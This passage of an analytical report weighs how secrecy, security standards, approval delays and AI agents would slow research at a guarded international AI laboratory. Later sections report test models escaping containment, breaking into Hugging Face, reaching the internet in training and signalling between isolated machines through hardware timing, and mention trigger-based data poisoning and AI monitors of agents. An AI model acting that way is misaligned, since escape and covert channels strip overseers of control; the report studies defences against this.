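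Besides hiding an idea, a secrecy order delayed the patent and often prevented the owner from selling the invention. Companies with many secret patents were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, even years after the war, and some may have stopped because patenting was unprofitable. AI researchers who publish a training method usually don't expect to sell it, so this commercial harm matters less to them.

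AI research also moves much faster. Three years of secrecy might cover one or two generations of antennas, but Muon was used to train a trillion-parameter model seven months after it appeared in a blog post. A ban of the same length could therefore interrupt more rounds of improvement in AI. The patent studies make it likely that secrecy substantially reduces follow-on work, but their percentages don't apply to AI.

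### A code that governments found first

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle but couldn't find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973, soon after a colleague told him about the problem. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a second within months.

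In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in California published the same general idea and a method like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT read their work and by April 1977 had a practical system, now called RSA, which was essentially the one Cocks had found. Getting from the general idea to a practical system took GCHQ almost four years and the open researchers about five months. Luck explains some of the difference, but GCHQ could show the problem only to its own staff, and years passed before a number theorist like Cocks heard about it.

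GCHQ also lacked outside criticism. Williamson delayed writing up an improved method until 1976, partly because he had come to doubt that the approach was secure. Outside GCHQ, mathematicians competed to break the new codes. In 1982, Shamir broke one of the best-known alternatives to RSA, four years after its publication. RSA survived similar attacks, which gave banks and software companies a reason to trust it. By the time GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, web browsers were already using RSA to protect credit card numbers.

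The British discovery had so little effect partly because of secrecy, but also because the computers of 1973 were too slow to make the method convenient and GCHQ had no wish to sell codes to the public. Demand grew rapidly only with the commercial internet in the 1990s. GCHQ's case also suggests that an organization with a monopoly on a discovery may fail to use it. Its mathematicians were years ahead, but the agency made little use of their discovery until outsiders had found it again.

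### Fusion after 1958

By the early 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all secretly trying to produce energy by fusing atoms in hot gas held by magnets. They kept the work secret partly because they worried that a fusion machine could help make plutonium for bombs. In 1956, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov surprised British scientists by describing some Soviet results in a lecture. The American and British governments declassified their programs in 1958, and all three countries showed their work at a conference in Geneva that September. The scientists found they had invented similar machines and struggled with the same problem, hot gas that kept escaping.

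The clearest benefit came ten years later. In 1968, Soviet scientists reported that their tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, held much hotter gas than Western machines. Many Western physicists doubted the measurements. In 1969, a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them. Princeton converted its largest machine into a tokamak the following year, and laboratories elsewhere soon built their own. Under the old secrecy rules, a British team could hardly have visited the machine, and the Americans might have spent years longer on worse designs.

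However, the decade after 1958 was mostly disappointing, so openness didn't produce quick progress. The British test also depended on the laser, which nobody had built until 1960, and later machines benefited from larger budgets. Governments released the research partly because fusion had proved so difficult that they no longer expected an early military use. The American government kept much of its laser fusion research secret until 1993, and Livermore's energy gain came nearly thirty years later. Openness clearly let fusion scientists check a surprising result and change direction.

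### Companies publish less, but progress continues

Frontier companies have become much more secretive, and their models have kept improving quickly. This is a serious objection to the idea that research needs openness.

Stanford (2025) reported that AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed their criteria, which may account for some of the fall, and the index covers much more than research methods. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's from 55 to 18. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of some of their largest models.

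Progress may have continued because companies bought many more computers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's score on a broad knowledge test came from computation, from techniques shared across the field, and from the developer's own techniques. At the frontier, computation explained 80–90% of performance.

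Over that period, the computation used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold. Shared techniques had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation. In the researchers' model, each tenfold increase in computation improves performance by one equal step, so extra computation contributed 3.7 steps and shared techniques about 0.9. Even if secrecy had halved the companies' progress from shared techniques, the best models would still have improved rapidly.

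This evidence is limited because the data end before most of the new reasoning models appeared and rely mainly on one test. Companies like OpenAI don't publish how much computation went into their newest models, so outsiders must estimate it. Mertens and colleagues also warn that progress could slow significantly if computing power grows more slowly, because developers would then depend more on better techniques. An international laboratory might face this problem early if its members deliberately limited its computing power.

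Knowledge of unpublished work also spreads between the companies when researchers change jobs. They do so often, as the departures from Google DeepMind showed, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. They aren't allowed to take documents with them, but they remember which approaches worked and which failed.

Released models also give away information. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Competitors could see that long chains of reasoning improved the answers, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model. Developers can also train their own models on a competitor's answers. Leaks spread information even faster. In early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with selected researchers,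 and programmers soon had the model running on laptops.

Finally, the secretive companies can read what more open ones publish. DeepSeek, for example, describes the design of its V4 models in detail, and it estimates that they are about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. If every developer became as secretive as OpenAI, each would have less to learn from. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers behind the frontier could catch up much more slowly if the leaders kept new techniques to themselves, though they would still gain in the long run if some shared progress continued.

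A single guarded laboratory would deliberately block most of these routes. Its researchers couldn't move to a competitor, its security staff would try to stop every leak, and it might never release its best models. The companies have recently progressed quickly despite partial secrecy, but that doesn't show that a laboratory could progress as quickly if no information left it and little reached it from outside.

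The laboratory would have one advantage over today's companies if it hired researchers from all of them, because those working in the same compartments could share what their former employers had kept secret. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the performance differences between models to company-specific techniques, so these techniques would be worth combining. Most of this benefit would come in the first year or two, but the lack of outside help would continue.

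### Delays, safety papers and trusted reviewers

The laboratory could publish its results after a delay, but outsiders would then often be improving methods it had already replaced. If better algorithms keep halving the computation needed every eight months, the best methods in three years will need about a twenty-third as much as today's. A six-month delay would preserve far more of the benefit, but it would give methods that were still useful to any country secretly breaking the treaty. Delay makes a method safer to release by making it less useful, which also reduces the value of outsiders' improvements to it.

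De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no effect from secrecy orders that lasted less than a year, but this doesn't show that short delays are harmless. The patent office usually took about two years to grant a patent and published nothing before then, so a short order hid almost nothing that would otherwise have been public.

Failed research is a better candidate for early release. Reports of failed experiments could save outside safety researchers time, and outsiders might see why an idea hadn't worked. But they could also help a treaty-breaking country avoid dead ends, so reviewers would have to check them too.

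The laboratory could also publish its safety research and keep the rest secret. Outsiders could then check the work in which mistakes matter most. But safety methods can also make models more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train AI systems from people's judgments of their behavior, partly to make systems follow human wishes. OpenAI later used this method to turn its language models into ChatGPT. A cautious reviewer at MAGIC might well have kept the method secret.

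Selective publication could also give a misleading picture. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities, and found that the companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use them. This can happen without anyone hiding results, since companies choose their own subjects. But a laboratory that decided which safety results to publish could leave out embarrassing ones, and outsiders couldn't repeat its experiments without access to its models.

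Cleared outside reviewers would address this last problem. Since 1960, the American government has had secret technical questions studied by JASON, a group of independent scientists, many of whom hold clearances. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's work on nuclear warheads. An AI laboratory could give university groups access to its methods and models in a secure building. In the earlier example, adding four cleared teams to the laboratory's own two would cut the average time to find the flaw from ten months to less than four. The experience of the wartime contractors who could ask to share their inventions offers some support for this idea.

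These reviewers would be better at finding mistakes than at inventing methods. The laboratory would choose them, so it could miss people like Jordan, who was little known before a public contest made his work easy to check. The reviewers would have to pass the same vetting as the staff and accept limits on their own publications. Each extra team would give spies another target, so the governments would probably keep the group small.

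## Secure computers, restricted tools and research done by AI

Experiments would take longer at a guarded laboratory even if nobody wanted to publish the results, because the security rules also cover the computers. At an AI company, a researcher can download a new method, adapt it with an AI assistant and start testing it within a few hours. A highly secured site would slow almost all of these steps.

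*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for such a site. A nonprofit task force wrote this first draft with help from security staff at frontier companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to stop the same attackers as RAND's level 5. The draft mainly covers model weights, but also research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. The task force wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

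### One experiment from start to finish

A researcher who reads about a new optimizer, as Moonshot's staff read about Muon, may want to try it on the laboratory's best model.

Under SL5, the network used to develop and run protected models has no connection to the outside world. RAND's level 4 also requires isolated networks for work with sensitive insights. Staff can reach the SL5 network only from a "Red Zone", a shielded and normally windowless area where phones, wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. A researcher there has to use a separate computer to look up an error message online, and can't show a graph to a distant colleague on a video call.

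Entering the Red Zone is difficult too. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five vetting tiers, but only people in the fifth and highest tier may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The lower tiers therefore help less than they seem to, because a fourth-tier researcher would still need someone from the fifth tier nearby all day. The task force has not yet settled how to vet people who aren't American citizens to an equivalent standard, which an international laboratory would have to do for much of its staff.

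Next, the researcher has to import the optimizer's code. It first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for hidden attacks, and people review some or all of what the software flags. The same procedure applies to training data, test questions, images and anything else an AI model might read. If the software flagged 1% of a million imported documents, staff would have 10,000 to review, although the draft allows them to check a sample instead.

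Code is harder to import because it usually depends on other people's code. RAND's level 3 already requires staff to audit outside software and to freeze the versions they use. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could carry out some attacks through shared software, so these checks have a purpose. But Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so the checks would delay the laboratory's work and might still miss an attack.

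When the researcher then adapts the code, RAND's level 4 forbids the use of AI coding assistants hosted outside the organization. Losing such help altogether would slow research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. But a laboratory with its own frontier model could run an assistant on its internal network, so the rule would hurt it less than it would hurt a small contractor that rents its AI from another company.

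If the researcher first tries the optimizer on a small, less sensitive model, the code can run in a confined part of the network without a full human review. Thiergart and colleagues allow this to keep prototyping fast. The rules are stricter for the laboratory's best model, which is in a "weight enclave", a separate network inside the main one. Staff must test all code and sign it cryptographically before it can run there, and nobody may write or edit code interactively inside the enclave.

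This makes fixing mistakes slow. Researchers normally find a bug, change a line and run the program again within minutes. In the enclave, every change would need new tests and a new signature. If that took a day, five small bugs would take a working week to fix instead of an afternoon. Researchers could find most bugs on the small model first, but some problems appear only in large models, such as the oversized numbers that Moonshot found when it scaled up Muon. Much safety research would also have to take place in the enclave, because researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights.

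Each enclave must fit in a single building. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model at several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry updates between sites on a disk once a day. Letting each member country host some of the laboratory's computers would be politically attractive, but it would therefore make training runs slower or smaller.

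### Getting results out of the enclave

When an experiment ends, the researcher wants to get the results out of the enclave. The enclave's hardware limits how much data can leave each second, so that copying the weights would take too long even for a thief who got past every other defense.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set the limit. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. To make copying it take at least a year, the laboratory could let out no more than about 63 kilobytes a second (2 × 10^12 bytes divided by 3.15 × 10^7 seconds). A table of test scores could leave the enclave almost immediately. A one-terabyte recording of the model's internal activity would take six months, so the researcher would have to analyze it inside, using only approved programs.

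The limit could be a bigger problem for AI agents. If 10,000 copies of the model each wrote 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they would produce 2 megabytes a second, about thirty times the limit. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a general plan for less capable models to carry out. Both would save bandwidth, but colleagues outside the enclave would see less of the reasoning behind the work, and the less capable models might carry out the plan badly.

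### What a day of waiting costs

Neither the SL5 draft nor RAND's study estimates how much research time these rules would take, but the effect of one delay is easy to calculate.

If an experiment takes *d* days and approval adds *a* days, a researcher who does one experiment after another loses a fraction *a*/(*a* + *d*) of the experiments they could otherwise do in a year. The table assumes that approval takes one day and that work continues around the clock all year.

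| Length of experiment | Experiments a year without approval | With a one-day approval | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2,920 | 324 | 89% |
| 1 day | 365 | 183 | 50% |
| 3 days | 122 | 91 | 25% |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 11.8 | 3% |

The same rule would hardly affect a big training run but would severely slow the small, quick tests that researchers use to decide what to put into it. The laboratory should therefore apply its slowest checks only to long runs. The SL5 draft partly does this by allowing unreviewed code to run outside the enclaves.

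Running experiments in parallel can remove the loss entirely. Suppose a researcher has enough computers to run three 3-day experiments at once and starts one each day, or 365 a year. If the laboratory introduces a one-day approval, the researcher submits each plan a day earlier and still starts 365 a year. At any moment, three experiments are running and a fourth is waiting for approval.

This works only when the researcher can plan the next experiment without knowing the result of the last. Ten experiments that build on one another would take 40 days instead of 30, however many computers the laboratory had. Researchers testing many settings of a known method could therefore mostly avoid the delay, but those trying to understand a surprising result could not.

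Managers could also approve experiments in groups. A reviewer might check a program once and let the researcher vary agreed settings without asking again. If one approval covered ten 3-day runs in a row, the loss would fall from 25% to 3%. But a dishonest researcher would have more opportunities to misuse a broader approval.

The wait for review also depends on the number of reviewers. If 200 researchers each submit one plan a day and a reviewer can check ten a day, the laboratory needs 20 reviewers. If it has only 15, the queue grows by 50 plans a day and the wait soon exceeds one day. Governments could pay for enough reviewers and better checking tools more easily than a company under commercial pressure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially.

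### OpenAI takes its training offline

The frontier company OpenAI has recently begun to work under some of these restrictions, mainly to contain its own models. In July 2026, models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools with possible internet access, then checked its research jobs one by one before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

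OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) acknowledges that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". At that point, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its new Astra model were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research to those systems first.

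OpenAI also gives one of the few published figures for the resources a security measure uses. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched, though this share varied widely between jobs. If a laboratory had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored all its models this way, it would have about 17% less for research (1 − 1/1.2). In practice the loss would be smaller, because not all research computing needs this kind of monitoring.

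A second incident led to a stricter rule. On September 20, a model reached the internet through a badly configured server during training, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. In October, the company announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this training to offline environments. Models now practice searching and browsing on a saved copy of the web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). Full isolation was not yet possible, because some tests needed outside connections to run and so that staff could monitor them. The rule was still in force on November 18, when OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

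No published figure seems to show whether the offline rule itself has slowed OpenAI down. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, but they didn't stop all research, and they were for fixing a system that had failed. A laboratory that was secure from the start might never need them. The saved web helps research because a repeated experiment uses exactly the same pages. But a model can't learn from it how to handle websites that change or respond to the model's actions, unless staff build imitations of them.

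OpenAI's rule is also much milder than SL5, because it isolates the models and not the researchers, who can presumably still read the live web at the same desk. But Thiergart and colleagues note that defenses against disobedient AI overlap substantially with defenses against foreign states, so frontier companies may adopt more of these measures for their own reasons. Constantin reports that Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations on October 9. If companies keep adding such restrictions, moving researchers from a company to an international laboratory would slow them less than it would have a year earlier.

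### How much of the research AI can do

Nationality rules, an eight-month wait for clearance and a ban on publishing can keep human researchers away from the laboratory, but they wouldn't prevent it from using AI agents. If agents did most of the research, the laboratory might need few of the people whom these obstacles would exclude or discourage.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to complete independence. "Led" means that the AI could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. The share Claude led had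 been under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully independently.

One weakness of the 26% figure is that Claude studied how people did each task and another copy of Claude gave the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the laboratory could not hire 26% fewer people, because people would still have to supervise the AI's work. If supervising a task takes a tenth as much human time as doing it, the human work falls to 74% + 2.6%, or about 77% of the original amount, and a laboratory that needed 1,000 researchers would need about 770. The laboratory might instead keep all 1,000 and do more research.

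In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to company figures reported by Udinmwen. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate on all research work could be lower.

A success rate of 46% saves less than 46% of the work, because someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes every failure from the beginning. The average task then takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves 29% of the person's time. For tasks at which agents fail 75% of the time, the same calculation gives 2.75 hours, a saving of 8%.

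Success on well-defined tasks doesn't show that agents can do open-ended research, where somebody must first find a question worth asking. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was still working towards an automated AI researcher, which it hoped to have by March 2028. People still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The company also expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

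These limits may not last long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. An international laboratory that opened several years from now would have much better agents than today's.

### Fewer people, but harder to replace

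AI agents would therefore reduce the number of clearances the laboratory needs but would not solve its hiring problem. They would first replace people who run well-defined tests or watch training runs. The laboratory would still need researchers who can choose a promising question and recognize a wrong answer. Many of these researchers are senior, have lived in several countries and have attractive jobs open to them elsewhere, so they are the people the laboratory is most likely to lose because of vetting and secrecy.

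Each refused clearance would also matter more if fewer people directed the research. Refusing one of 1,000 researchers who share the work equally removes 0.1% of the laboratory's direction, while refusing one of 100 people who direct AI agents to do the rest removes 1%. Those who passed vetting would have more leverage to demand higher pay or the right to publish. Each would also know more, because directing a large part of the research requires seeing its results, so a spy among the 100 could do more damage than one among the 1,000.

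On the other hand, a laboratory that needs only 100 people could pay very high salaries, start vetting each candidate long before the job began, and give every case to an experienced investigator. If enough of the world's best research directors were willing to join on these terms, the nationality rules would matter less. But the laboratory would still have to train their successors, and people normally learn to direct research by first doing the simpler tasks that AI agents would take over.

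### An assistant that can read everything

AI assistants could also leak secrets between the laboratory's compartments. An assistant is most useful when it can search all the laboratory's code and documents, but a researcher in one compartment might then ask an innocent question and receive an answer based on another compartment's secret method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this. They also warn that an attacker could poison a model's training data so that the model reveals secrets when its input contains a particular trigger.

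The laboratory could give each compartment its own copy of the assistant, with access only to that compartment's files. This would limit what the assistant could look up, but not what it had learned in training. If the laboratory trained the model on everyone's code, any copy might reveal another compartment's methods. RAND's level 2 already includes controls on using algorithmic insights as training data. Following that rule strictly would mean training the assistant on less of the work it was supposed to help with.

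Separate copies might also find ways to communicate. When OpenAI had its strongest models test its new defenses, some escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. Others passed signals between isolated machines through the timing of shared hardware, Constantin reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and began monitoring these hidden channels, but it expects future models to find more. An international laboratory might need separate computers for each compartment, which would leave some idle while other compartments waited for computing time.

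A single assistant with access to everything could, however, reduce the damage that compartments do to research. If one team was about to repeat another's failed experiment, the assistant could advise it to stop without explaining why. Even that advice would reveal something, and a researcher could learn a good deal by proposing many experiments and seeing which ones the assistant discouraged. The laboratory could limit the number of questions or have a security officer review the warnings. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much duplication such a system would prevent or how much information it would leak.

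### Faster agents make approvals more expensive

As agents speed up the rest of the work, each security check takes a larger share of the total time. Suppose agents shorten the three-day experiment to one day while human approval still takes a day. Each experiment then takes two days instead of four, including approval, so the laboratory can do twice as many. It could have done three times as many if approval had never been required. The share of experiments lost to approval rises from 25% to 50%.

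The laboratory could let AI do the checking too. Anthropic already relies on AI to supervise its agents, according to IT之家. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 records a week, and people examine roughly the 50 most urgent.

This system checks for dangerous behavior by agents, so a secret laboratory would have to adapt it to detect spies and stolen methods. Automatic approval in seconds would remove nearly all the delay in the table, even for three-hour experiments. But if the same model wrote and approved the experiments, a hidden fault or a successful attack could affect both the experiments and their approval. A laboratory guarding against the strongest states would probably keep human approval for access to its weights and use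 automatic checks for small experiments, where waiting slows research the most.
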